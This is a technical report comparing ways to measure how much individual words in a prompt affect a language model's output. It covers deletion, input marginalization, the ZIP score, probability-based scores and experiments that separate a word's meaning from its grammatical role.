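
### Words that are easy to guess

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) raises this as its main objection to input marginalization. In its example, a classifier has to decide whether "A group of people prepare cars for racing" contradicts "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is hidden.

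Suppose the classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 for the original text and 0.05 with any other word in place of "hot". It could hardly rely on the word more, but the score is

$$0.95-(0.9997\times0.95+0.0003\times0.05)=0.00027.$$

If deleting "hot" also lowers the output to 0.05, the deletion score is 0.90.

The same thing happens with any predictable word. Let $p$ be the probability of the original word and $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ the average output over all other substitutes, weighted by their probabilities. The formula then simplifies to

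$$r(x_i)=(1-p)\big(f(x)-\bar f_{\text{other}}\big).$$

The factor $1-p$ depends only on the text and the language model. It sets a ceiling on the score that no classifier can exceed.

Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first guess was the hidden word for 49% of the tokens in film reviews, and for 59% and 65% in two other datasets. BERT gave these correct guesses an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. They derived a typical ceiling of 0.19 from the 0.81 figure.

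That ceiling applies to differences in probability, but Kim and colleagues and Pham and colleagues compute differences in log-odds, which can be far larger. Suppose a classifier gives the original text a probability of 0.9996 and any altered text 0.05. If BERT assigns the original word a probability of 0.81, the average output after replacement is 0.819 and the log-odds fall by 9.1, compared with 15.5 for deletion. For "hot", replacement lowers the log-odds by only 0.8. The objection is therefore strong for words that are almost certain, but weaker for words with a probability of 0.81.

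Pham and colleagues also replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which should change any score that describes the classifier. The scores of "hot" and "air" stayed near zero in all three attempts. Across the film reviews, 62% of the scores from input marginalization changed sign, compared with 71% of those from deletion. The difference is modest, but it was in the same direction on the second dataset.

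One possible fix is to leave the original word out of the average, which would raise the score of "hot" to 0.90. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining candidates are too implausible. BERT's second choice was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, and "compressed air balloons" is the kind of unfamiliar input that substitution was meant to avoid. The objection is weaker for a word with a probability of 0.6, which usually has several ordinary alternatives.

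### Whether a near-zero score is wrong

Harbecke replies that substitution is meant to remove a word's information while keeping the structure of the sentence. If the context already makes the word almost certain, the word adds very little information, so a score near zero is correct. Conditional permutation likewise gives each of two identical columns a score near zero.

The reply works for explaining what "hot" tells someone who has read the rest of the sentence, but less well for explaining what the classifier relies on, because BERT guesses the missing word and the classifier may be unable to. In the example, the classifier's output drops sharply without "hot", so the classifier isn't using the redundancy in the text.

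Even as a measure of information, the score can miss an entire phrase. BERT gives "air" a probability of 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963 when each is hidden alone. All three words in the phrase score close to zero because each is predictable from the other two, although the phrase may be the whole reason for the contradiction. Hiding the words together would reveal the phrase's effect. Kim and colleagues extend their formula to pairs by drawing one word and then the other to fit it.

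The reply can also mislead someone who edits prompts. Suppose BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.9 in "Do not mention prices unless asked", and every other candidate makes the chatbot mention four prices instead of none. Replacing the word changes the count by an average of 0.4 prices, while deleting it changes the count by 4. A reader could guess the word if the prompt had a blank in its place, but deletion doesn't leave a blank.

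### Comparison with plain deletion

Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with deletion on three datasets. One contains film reviews of about 20 tokens each, and another contains sentence pairs like the one about balloons. The third has questions about passages, with about 300 tokens per example. All the classifiers were versions of BERT.

In two of their six tests, they altered the highest-scoring words one by one until they had changed a fifth of the text, and recorded how quickly the classifier's output fell. They deleted the words in one test and replaced them with BERT's guesses in the other. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A lower figure is better because it means the output fell faster.

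| Dataset | How the test alters words | Input marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way it does. This is unsurprising, because deletion scores are highest for the words whose deletion lowers the output most, which is nearly what the deletion test measures. Kim and colleagues reported only the replacement test, and compared their method with placeholder tokens but not with deletion.

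Two further tests delete or replace the 10%, 20% or 30% of words ranked most important in every film review and then train new classifiers, which should be less accurate if the importance scores are good. Deleting the top 10% lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores and to 76.2% with input marginalization (p = 0.037 for the difference between the two methods). The other five comparisons found no significant difference, so this is weak evidence that deletion scores are better. Both methods clearly find words that matter, since deleting a random 10% lowered accuracy only to 89.2%.

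The fifth test compares the scores with words that people had highlighted. Deletion matched the highlights slightly better than input marginalization on film reviews and much better on long passages, where it recovered 29% of the highlighted words and input marginalization only 6%. A match shows that an explanation looks sensible to people, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful. The last test is the one with random numbers in the classifier. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization is better than deletion.

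Their explanation is that deleting one word does little damage. Deletion lowered accuracy by 3.5, 4.9 and 1.1 points on the three datasets, while replacement lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2. Fluent substitutes helped more with LIME, a method that removes many random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the outputs. LIME removes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling the gaps with BERT's guesses improved LIME's results in the retraining tests, but not its agreement with people.

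The finding about single deletions may not hold for instructions, where losing a word such as "not" can reverse the request.

Fluent substitutes can also understate how much a grammatical sentence depends on its words. Harbecke tested this with a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical. BERT often repaired incorrect sentences, for example by changing "John paid me against the book" to "John paid me for the book", but it rarely broke correct ones. The average word therefore scored 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones. No word in "This teacher is a genius" scored above 0.056, although many other words in the same places would have made the sentence ungrammatical. On this task, the scores correlated with deletion scores at only 0.25, compared with 0.52 for film reviews.

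### The ZIP score

Averaging over hundreds of substitutes is expensive when a model has to write a new answer for each one. Gohari Sadr and colleagues use only about nine altered prompts per word. Their measure, the ZIP score (for "zero-shot importance of perturbation"), applies to zero-shot prompts, which give an instruction without worked examples. It has these steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes ten synonyms of the word and ten co-hyponyms, which are other members of the same category, such as "blue" for "green". A further version of the prompt leaves the word out.
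2. A model that compares the meanings of sentences scores each altered prompt against the original. Those with a similarity of 30% or less drop out.
3. GPT-4 judges whether each remaining prompt is meaningful and grammatical, and those that fail drop out too.
4. The model under study solves the same problems with the original prompt and with every altered prompt that is left.

If there are $N$ problems and $k$ altered prompts $P_{i1},\dots,P_{ik}$ for word $i$, the score is

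$$\mathrm{ZIP}(w_i)=100\cdot\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}d_t(P,P_{ij}).$$

For problems with a definite answer, $d_t$ is 1 if the altered prompt leads to a different answer and 0 if it doesn't. For translations, it is the absolute change in BLEU, computed against a reference translation.

For example, the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" might accompany the question "Is 29 prime?" GPT-4 proposes "pause", "glimpse" and "look" for "breath", and the filters reject "glimpse". If the model still answers "prime" when "pause" replaces "breath" but answers "composite" when "look" does, the score of "breath" for this problem is 50.

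To allow for variation between runs (the temperature was 0.5), Gohari Sadr and colleagues rerun the original prompt as many times as there are altered prompts. They compare the two sets of scores with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether scores in one set tend to be higher than in the other. A word counts as significantly important if the p-value is below 0.05.

### Twenty prompts with a known answer

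To validate the score, Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 20 prompts in which one word determines the correct output, such as "green" in "Say the word green". A method succeeds if it gives that word the highest score. They compared ZIP with LIME, which used 50 random removals per prompt.

| Model | ZIP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 80% |
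| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 55% |

On GPT-4o mini, ZIP failed on "Print carrot with no additional text", where it ranked "Print" first, and on "Can you mention the direction up in our chat?", where it ranked "direction" first. LIME often ranked words such as "Say", "Output" and "the" first. On the other models, ties for first place count as successes for ZIP, including one between "Print", "digits" and "123".

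With only 20 prompts, the result for GPT-4o mini is less certain than it looks. ZIP alone succeeded on seven prompts and LIME alone on one. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. But ZIP also did better on the other three models, so its advantage is probably real.

It is less clear why ZIP does better, because it differs from LIME in two ways: it uses substitutes, and it alters one word at a time. The experiment did not test deleting single words, which might work just as well, since a prompt without "green" doesn't specify which word to say. These prompts are also unusually easy, because the model only has to copy the key word into its answer. ZIP's success on them doesn't show that it can rank the words of "Let's think step-by-step", which affect the answer less directly.

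### Results by task and word class

The main experiments covered seven well-known instructions. The contrast between "step-by-step" for mathematics and "think" for reasoning comes from GPT-4o mini's results. In the two translation instructions, that model's highest-scoring words were "translation" and "refine". Other models fit the pattern less well. For Llama 2, "Let's" scored higher than "step-by-step" on algebra problems, and no word in the instruction was significant on school mathematics.

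Many of the rankings depend on tiny differences in score. For GPT-4o mini on the algebra problems, the top three words of one instruction were "description", "ignore" and "irrelevant", with scores of 30.7, 30.4 and 30.3. Each score averages roughly 1,350 comparisons (150 problems times about nine altered prompts). Even if the comparisons were all independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The significance test compares each word with reruns of the original prompt, so it can't show that one word matters more than another.

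Scores were higher on tasks where the model was less accurate:

| Problems | Accuracy of GPT-4o mini | ZIP score of the top word in "Let's think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 68.3% | 28.4 |
| School mathematics | 91.6% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 96.9% | 3.8 |

Gohari Sadr and colleagues report correlations stronger than −0.99 and conclude that instructions have more influence on difficult tasks. But each correlation comes from only three datasets, and two of the five correlations are not significant. A simpler explanation is that a model that is unsure of an answer will change it more often between runs, even with the same prompt, which raises the ZIP score of every word.

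Nouns made up between 47% and 66% of the significant words, depending on the model, and base-form verbs came second. These shares are hard to interpret unless we know how many nouns the instructions contain. If half of the tested words were nouns, about half of the significant words would be nouns even if word class made no difference. Nouns may also be easier to replace with a word that changes the meaning, since most have many co-hyponyms.

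### Synonyms and removals in one average

The ZIP score combines three tests. Replacing a word with a synonym shows whether the exact wording matters, replacing it with a co-hyponym shows how the model responds to a different request, and removing it shows what happens without the word. Gohari Sadr and colleagues average all three because they argue that a word is important if any meaningful alteration changes the output.

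The average can hide large differences between a word's alterations. Suppose a word has eight synonyms that each change 5% of the answers, while removing the word changes 90%. Its ZIP score is (8 × 5 + 90)/9, or 14.4. A second word whose nine altered prompts each change 14.4% of the answers gets the same score. The answers depend on the first word's meaning, which any of the synonyms can supply, but are only mildly sensitive to any alteration of the second. This difference matters to someone shortening the prompt, since removing the first word changes far more answers than removing the second. Nearest-neighbour swaps, as in Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, would miss almost all of the first word's importance.

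Co-hyponyms raise a different problem, because they can change what the prompt asks for. When "blue" replaces "green" in "Say the word green", GPT-4o mini answers "Blue", as the new prompt asks. The high score of "green" shows that the model follows the instruction, but it doesn't measure what the model would do without the word.

The mixture also varies from word to word, because the filters reject ungrammatical removals. They accept removing "step-by-step" from "Let's think step-by-step", which leaves "Let's think", but reject removing "work" from the longer instruction, which leaves "Take a deep breath and on this problem step-by-step". The score for "step-by-step" therefore includes a removal and the score for "work" doesn't, so the two scores measure different things. The filters also make mistakes, such as accepting "study on this problem". Reporting separate scores for synonyms, co-hyponyms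 and removal would avoid most of these difficulties and require no new answers from the model.

### Using the model's own probabilities

Input marginalization uses BERT to estimate which words fit, so its scores depend on a second model. Shilpika and colleagues avoid this by taking the probabilities from the model under study. To score a token, they divide the probability of the model's answer given the full prompt by the answer's average probability over everything that could appear in that token's place, then take the logarithm.

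A model that predicts the next token sees only the text to the left of a gap, so it can't directly say which token fits between two pieces of text. Bayes' rule solves this. Let $x_{<i}$ be the prompt before position $i$ and $x_{>i}$ the prompt after it. The probability of token $v$ in the gap is

$$q(v)=\frac{P(v\mid x_{<i})\,P(x_{>i}\mid x_{<i},v)}{\sum_u P(u\mid x_{<i})\,P(x_{>i}\mid x_{<i},u)}.$$

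A token fits well if it is likely after the left part and makes the right part likely. If $r$ is the answer and $x_{i\to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ at position $i$, the score is

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid x)}{\sum_v q(v)\,P(r\mid x_{i\to v})}.$$

Take the prompt "Name a French cheese" and the answer "Brie", and suppose only three words fit the gap:

| Word | Probability after "Name a" | Probability of "cheese" next | $q$ | Probability of "Brie" |
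|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| soft | 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| famous | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The average probability of "Brie" is 0.336, so "French" scores ln(0.40/0.336), or 0.17 nats. In the earlier example, deleting "French" lowered the probability to 0.05, for a score of 2.08 nats.

The objection about predictable words applies here too. The average in the denominator includes the original token, so it is at least $q(x_i)P(r\mid x)$, and the score can't exceed $-\log q(x_i)$. For "French" that limit is 0.51 nats. A token with a probability of 0.9997 can score at most 0.0003 nats, no matter how long the answer is or how much it depends on the token.

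Unlike the other methods, this one also provides a way to identify predictable tokens. Shilpika and colleagues calculate the entropy of each position,

$$S_i=-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v),$$

which is zero when only one token fits and grows as more tokens fit equally well. A score near zero with low entropy means that the context already determines the token. A score near zero with high entropy means that many tokens would fit and the choice hardly affects the answer. In tests with eight small models and seven prompts, scores near zero mostly came with low entropy. The exceptions were the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

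A negative score means that the likely alternatives would make the answer more probable than the original token does. One prompt began with the label "Passage", which Llama 3.2 1B splits into two tokens. The second token, "age", had a negative score, and the model ranked "entence", as in "Sentence", higher. Its answer to the original prompt was muddled but included the right year, 1997. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the answer began "The answer is 1997".

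The score usually did better than five other methods or came close to the best of them. But the deletion test replaces tokens instead of deleting them, so it may favour methods based on replacement, as Pham and colleagues found with BERT. The score also takes a lot of computation because it sums over the entire vocabulary for every position in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable tokens, which worked well for Kim and colleagues. The probabilities may be less reliable for chatbots, whose later training usually focuses on writing answers rather than predicting what users type.

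Low entropy doesn't show whether the model uses a predictable token. The word "hot" would have a score near zero and the same entropy whether the answer depended entirely on it or ignored it. Telling these cases apart requires a prompt in which "hot" is missing or different, even if such a prompt is unlikely to occur.

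## Separating what a word means from its grammatical job

Deleting "hot" would show how the classifier responds without it, but deleting a word can also damage the grammar of the sentence. The importance score combines the two effects. The argument has three premises:

1. A word in a sentence contributes a meaning of its own, and it also links other words.
2. Removing the word removes both contributions at once, and the remaining words may then combine in a new way.
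3. The score is a single number, the total change in the output.

So the score can't show whether the change came from the lost meaning, the lost link or the new combination.

Deleting "letter" from the prompt "Write a respectful letter to the landlord for the tenant" leaves "Write a respectful to the landlord for the tenant", in which "write" has no object and "respectful" has no noun to describe. The model might still produce a letter, since "write to the landlord" is a complete request, or it might respond with a question about what to write. A question would be a large change in the output, but it wouldn't show that the output depends on whether the prompt requests a letter or an email.

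Deleting "to" leaves "Write a respectful letter the landlord for the tenant". The word "to" has little meaning of its own, but it marks the landlord as the recipient. Without it, the model could treat the landlord as the sender and the tenant as the recipient, which would change almost every sentence of the letter.

Deleting "respectful", by contrast, leaves a complete sentence whose other words combine as before, so the score mostly reflects the word's meaning. The second premise is therefore much weaker for optional modifiers than for other words. The cause also doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the effect of cutting a word, though it does matter when a score is supposed to show what the model relies on, or when someone compares the scores of words with different jobs, such as "letter" and "respectful".

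### Five versions of one prompt

The following design is this report's own synthesis. It runs the original prompt and four altered versions. Three replace the word with another word of the same class and inflection, an invented word with the same ending, or a placeholder, and the fourth deletes it. Unlike the ZIP score, the design keeps each version's results separate. Hackmann and colleagues suggest substitution as a possible extension of their masking method.

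Suppose the text score is the number of courteous phrases in the answer, averaged over many runs. Every version of the prompt ends with "to the landlord for the tenant".

| Version | Testing "respectful" | Score | Testing "letter" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Write a respectful letter | 6 | Write a respectful letter | 6 |
| Same class | Write a playful letter | 2 | Write a respectful report | 6 |
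| Invented word | Write a brontful letter | 2 | Write a respectful plonter | 5 |
| Placeholder | Write a _ letter | 2 | Write a respectful _ | 4 |
| Nothing | Write a letter | 2 | Write a respectful | 2 |

Both words have a deletion score of 4. The other versions show that the reasons differ:

- The original minus the same-class version estimates the effect of using this word instead of another that could do the same job.
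- The original minus the invented word estimates the effect of the word's meaning while the grammar stays in place.
- The invented word minus the placeholder estimates the effect of the word's visible form, including any ending that marks its class.
- The placeholder minus nothing estimates the effect of closing the gap, including any new way of combining the remaining words.

If $O$, $I$, $P$ and $D$ are the average scores for the original, the invented word, the placeholder and the deletion, then

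$$O-D=(O-I)+(I-P)+(P-D).$$

For "respectful" this gives 4 = 4 + 0 + 0, so the whole effect comes from meaning. For "letter" it gives 4 = 1 + 1 + 2, so most of the effect comes from grammar. The differences must keep their signs, because their absolute values don't generally sum to the total effect.

Splitting the score requires more runs. The difference between the share due to meaning, $O-I$, and the rest, $I-D$, is $O-2I+D$. If single answers have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each version gets $n$ independent answers, the estimate of this difference has variance $6\sigma^2/n$, compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for the plain deletion score, so it needs three times as many answers per version for the same precision. For a text score that counts words, with a standard deviation of 40 and 50 answers per version, the standard error is about 14 words instead of 8.

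*Text analysis and deep learning* (2021) points out that one word can replace another only if both work as the same part of speech in that sentence. Its example is "pet", which is usually a noun but can serve as an adjective that "collared" could replace, so a dictionary's label is not enough to choose a substitute. A substitute verb must also take the same kind of object as the original. "Sleep a respectful letter" is broken even though "sleep" has the right verb form.

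*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) describes a way to replace real words with invented ones. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took invented English words that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility and added regular endings by rule. They then used each form to replace only words with the same detailed grammatical label, such as plural noun or third-person verb.

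### The meaning that a substitute brings

In the same-class version, the substitute's own meaning can affect the result. If "playful" replaced "respectful" and the text score counted jokes, "respectful" would appear to suppress them when "playful" had added them. Averaging over several substitutes makes the result depend less on any one of them but doesn't remove the problem.

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) present ConceptX, a method that scores only content words, in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*. It can remove each word, replace it with a neutral word proposed by GPT-4o mini, or replace it with an antonym from a lexical database. They concede that neutrality is hard to define, and offer antonyms as the more reproducible choice. But an antonym is far from neutral. Replacing "respectful" with "disrespectful" asks for a rude letter, which reverses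 the instruction as deleting "not" did, so the difference is likely to be larger than the effect of leaving the word out.

Amara and colleagues prefer replacement because removal often disrupts the grammar and makes the output erratic. Yet when they tested their scores, they replaced the removed words with ellipses, citing an earlier finding that the choice between deletion, default tokens and random words made no significant difference to performance. The two positions are compatible because the choice of removal method can change the scores of individual words without changing the average result of a test.

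An invented word has no dictionary meaning, but the model may infer one from context. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that language models can make sense of text in which nonsense strings replace most or all of the content words. In their example, a model translates "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". If a model can do that, it can probably guess that a "plonter" someone writes to a landlord is some kind of letter. Comparing the results for the original and invented words would then understate how much the original word's meaning matters.

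A model might also not use the ending "-ful" to recognise "brontful" as an adjective. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that large language models are much less sensitive than people to the parts of invented words. The word's place before "letter" would still help. A simple check is to ask the model, in a separate run, what part of speech the invented word is.

The invented word can also have an effect of its own, just as an underscore can, if the model responds by asking what a "plonter" is. The method can tolerate these problems as long as the two replacements give roughly the same effect. For "respectful" they both give an effect of 4, which is good evidence that the effect comes from meaning. If they had given 4 and 0, the result would depend on the replacement, and the split between meaning and grammatical job would mean little.

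### Words with few substitutes

The design works poorly for function words. "To" could become "about", "from" or "against", but each changes how the letter relates to the landlord. Expressing that relation is both the word's meaning and its grammatical job, so no replacement can change one and keep the other. An invented preposition is no better, because English rarely gains new ones and a model would probably take "florp" in "a letter florp the landlord" for a noun or a name.

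Removing grammar while keeping meaning runs into the same difficulty. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity* (2023) tried to do this by dropping the function words from texts. Without "and" and "or", a model can't distinguish "A and B" from "A or B", and dropping the pronouns removed the subjects or objects of some verbs. According to the paper, it isn't clear how to avoid this. For function words, it is probably best to report the deletion score and the scores of a few real alternatives, without claiming to separate meaning from grammar.

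### Whether the two effects add up

The three differences always sum to the deletion score, but that is only arithmetic. The design removes the meaning first, while the grammar is intact, and then removes the grammar. The opposite order could give different shares. Let $f_{11}$ be the score with meaning and grammar both present, $f_{01}$ with only the grammar, $f_{10}$ with only the meaning, and $f_{00}$ with neither. The interaction is

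$$f_{11}-f_{01}-f_{10}+f_{00}.$$

If the interaction between meaning and grammar is zero, their effects add up and the order in which they are measured doesn't matter. Otherwise, part of the effect exists only when a meaningful word is in its proper place, and there is no unique way to assign that part to meaning or to grammar.

The five versions can't estimate the interaction because none of them keeps the word's meaning while removing its grammatical role. A sixth version could move the word out of its sentence, as in "Letter. Write a respectful to the landlord for the tenant". This is only an approximation, since a model may well process the word as if it were still in its original position.

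In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested all four combinations of meaning and grammar, each kept or removed, on whole sentences. They took 750 natural sentences and made three altered versions of each. Word lists contain the content words in random order. Nonsense sentences keep the function words and word order but replace the content words with invented ones. Nonword lists contain the invented words in random order.

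They gave all four versions to 16 models, ranging from BERT to Mistral 7B. For each model, they measured the distance between its internal representations of each pair of texts. They then correlated these distances between models. A correlation of 1 means that the distances have the same order in both models.

| | Sentence structure | No sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Real content words | at least about 0.48 | 0.38 |
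| Invented content words | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Natural sentences had the highest agreement. The 0.48 used here is a lower limit because it comes from sentences with a single invented word. Compared with nonword lists, real words alone add 0.07 and sentence structure alone adds 0.03, for a sum of 0.10. Having both adds at least 0.17, so more than a third of that gain requires the combination.

This comparison measures agreement between models, not their answers, so it doesn't show how large the interaction is for a prompt. The lists also lack function words, so the structure column differs in more than word order. When Wu and Khosla repeated the comparison with texts from another research group, the three altered conditions differed less from each other.

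The result for single words is more encouraging. Agreement stayed near 0.48 whether the invented word replaced a noun, a verb or an adjective. One invented word therefore seems to cause a mild disturbance, which supports using one in a prompt.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found another sign that meaning and grammar are hard to separate inside a model. They tested two syntactic probes, which are small models trained to work out a sentence's grammatical structure from another model's internal representations. Researchers had taken the success of such probes as evidence that models like BERT represent grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in sentences with nonsense words, keeping the grammar the same. One of the probes then identified 15.4 percentage points fewer of the links between words, on average over three models, so the probes had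 relied partly on meaning. The drop doesn't show that the models are bad at grammar, because the probes had been trained only on ordinary sentences.

A model's training probably also affects how much it depends on meaning. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary text and on text with the content words randomly replaced by others from the same detailed word class, so that the inflections still fitted. They measured how much the models depend on meaning by the difference in prediction error between the two. This difference was smaller if the models had first trained briefly on artificial sequences with a grammar-like structure. A split between meaning and grammar measured on one model may therefore not hold for another.

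### Nouns and verbs

Meaning may be harder to separate from grammatical job for verbs than for nouns, because much of a verb's meaning is tied to the structure around it. "Abigail blicked Betty" suggests that Abigail did something to Betty, even though the verb is invented, while "Abigail and Betty blicked" doesn't. Linguists call the use of such clues to learn verbs syntactic bootstrapping.

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, tested whether language models learn this way. They trained small models of the RoBERTa and GPT-2 types on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children, in three versions:

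- The original text contains sentences such as "you can eat your supper when it's cooked".
- The replaced text keeps the main verb and the word order but swaps the other content words for words of the same class, which gives "you can eat your one when it's built".
- The shuffled text keeps the words but scrambles them.

The RoBERTa models then had to guess a hidden verb in an ordinary sentence, and the GPT-2 models had to give the original sentence a higher probability than a copy with the wrong verb. Both kinds of model did best after training on the original text and worst after training on the shuffled text, so losing the word order hurt verb learning more than losing the accompanying words. A matching experiment kept a noun and replaced the content words around it, and for nouns, training on this replaced text hurt learning the most.

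The effect was stronger for verbs that describe mental states, such as "want", "know" and "think". Shuffling lowered the GPT-2 models' accuracy by 9 points for these verbs and by 5 for physical verbs such as "push" and "eat". This resembles the result of an earlier experiment in which adults guessed a missing word from silent videos of mothers and children. They identified 45% of nouns but only 15% of verbs. Given only the grammatical frame, they identified 51.7% of verbs.

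These experiments concern how models learn words, not how a trained model responds when a word is missing from a prompt. Still, they suggest that an invented verb keeps more of the original's meaning than an invented noun does, because the frame supplies part of it. If so, comparing the original with the invented word would understate the role of meaning more for "write" than for "letter".

### Answers that follow a sentence pattern

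A model can also learn to treat a grammatical pattern as a clue to the answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a pattern as a sequence of word classes. "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. The paper reports that a model still answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar pattern.

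To study this in a controlled setting, they trained OLMo 2 models further on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. Statements about countries, for example, linked the subject to the country with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". Every pattern was deliberately vague, so that its meaning wouldn't reveal which kind of answer was expected. The table shows how often the models that had also been trained to follow instructions answered correctly.

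| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Antonyms, same pattern | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Random words, same pattern | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Wording from another kind of fact | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

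Reversing the meaning with antonyms hardly changed the answers, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning lowered accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. This conclusion has limits, because accuracy collapsed when random words were put into the same pattern. The models seem to need both the pattern and roughly familiar words. Memory of the facts can't explain everything either, since accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the same facts were expressed in wording that belonged to another kind of fact.

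Using only one removal method on a model of this kind would be misleading. Replacing a key word with its antonym would give the word an importance near zero. Deleting the same word would break the pattern and might change the answer, although Shaib and colleagues didn't test single deletions. Both scores would be correct, and the gap between them would be evidence that the model relies on the pattern.

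The results for models without this special training are less convincing. GPT-4o was asked to judge the sentiment of short texts, with the words of the instruction replaced by synonyms. Its accuracy was 0.69 with familiar patterns and 0.36 with unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with synonyms too, so some gap would appear even if patterns had no influence. They call the GPT-4o results speculative, though their reason is that they don't know whether the model's training included these patterns. They didn't test reasoning models.

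### Models that read broken text well

One objection to the whole argument is that broken grammar hardly affects models any more. If a model understands "Write a respectful to the landlord" as easily as a person does, the deletion score mainly reflects the missing meaning, and four altered versions are unnecessary.

Some evidence for this comes from the nonsense sentences of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, and some from tests in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The tests gave models a garbled passage followed by a question in normal English. Some passages stated facts about made-up entities, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Others were simple school mathematics problems. One kind of garbling shuffled the words and inserted special characters. The other used gibberish-looking strings that an automatic search had selected because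 models could translate them back. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Passage | Fact lookup | Simple mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled, with special characters | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Selected gibberish | 0.88 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o found most of the facts in shuffled text but solved only a quarter of the mathematics problems. Finding a fact may only require spotting the right keyword, but a mathematics problem depends on which number belongs to which thing, just as an instruction can depend on who should write to whom. Deleting one word does far less damage than shuffling a passage, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a single deletion today.

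But a model that copes with a broken sentence may do so by restoring the missing word, which undoes the deletion. If the model restores the word with probability $r$, the expected deletion score is $1-r$ times what it would otherwise be. Substitution with BERT's guesses lowers the scores of predictable words in the same way, but here the model under study does the guessing. The model can also restore the wrong word. "Write a respectful letter the landlord for the tenant" becomes a fluent sentence with either "to" or "from" in the gap, and "from" makes the landlord the sender.

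One way to estimate $r$ is to give the model the altered prompt in separate runs and ask it to write out the instruction in full. If most of the rewritten prompts contain the deleted word, a low deletion score is poor evidence that the word doesn't matter.

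## Why small grammatical words can score high

Function words, whose role is mainly grammatical, sometimes get high importance scores even when they have nothing to do with the topic. Jiang and colleagues give an example from Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, as it wrote out its reasoning before answering a question. Its text so far ended with "While they are not a", and the most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered the probability of "complete" to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely next word, at 12.1%.

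There are at least four possible explanations:

- The word carries structure that the sentence needs. "And" shows which phrases belong together, and the model may combine them differently without it.
- Position matters. Closing the gap moves the later tokens, and the last token of a prompt has a special role because the model predicts the next token from there.
- The model stores information about earlier text at function words and punctuation marks, so deleting one of them also deletes what it had stored there.
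- The removal itself does the damage. Deleting any word makes the text less familiar, and some other word would have done just as well.

A single deletion can't distinguish these explanations, for the same reason it can't separate a word's meaning from its grammatical role. But the explanations predict different results in other experiments.

### Removing the same number of other words

If the removal itself lowers performance, deleting content words should lower it at least as much as deleting the same number of function words. Many experiments don't make this comparison. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) removed punctuation and stop words from two tests. Stop words are very common words, mostly function words, that text-processing software often discards. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong hides a few relevant facts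 in up to 4,000 tokens of other text. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Removed | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, BABILong | Mistral 7B, MMLU | Mistral 7B, BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 38.8 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 36.8 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 32.2 |
| Stop words | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 32.4 |
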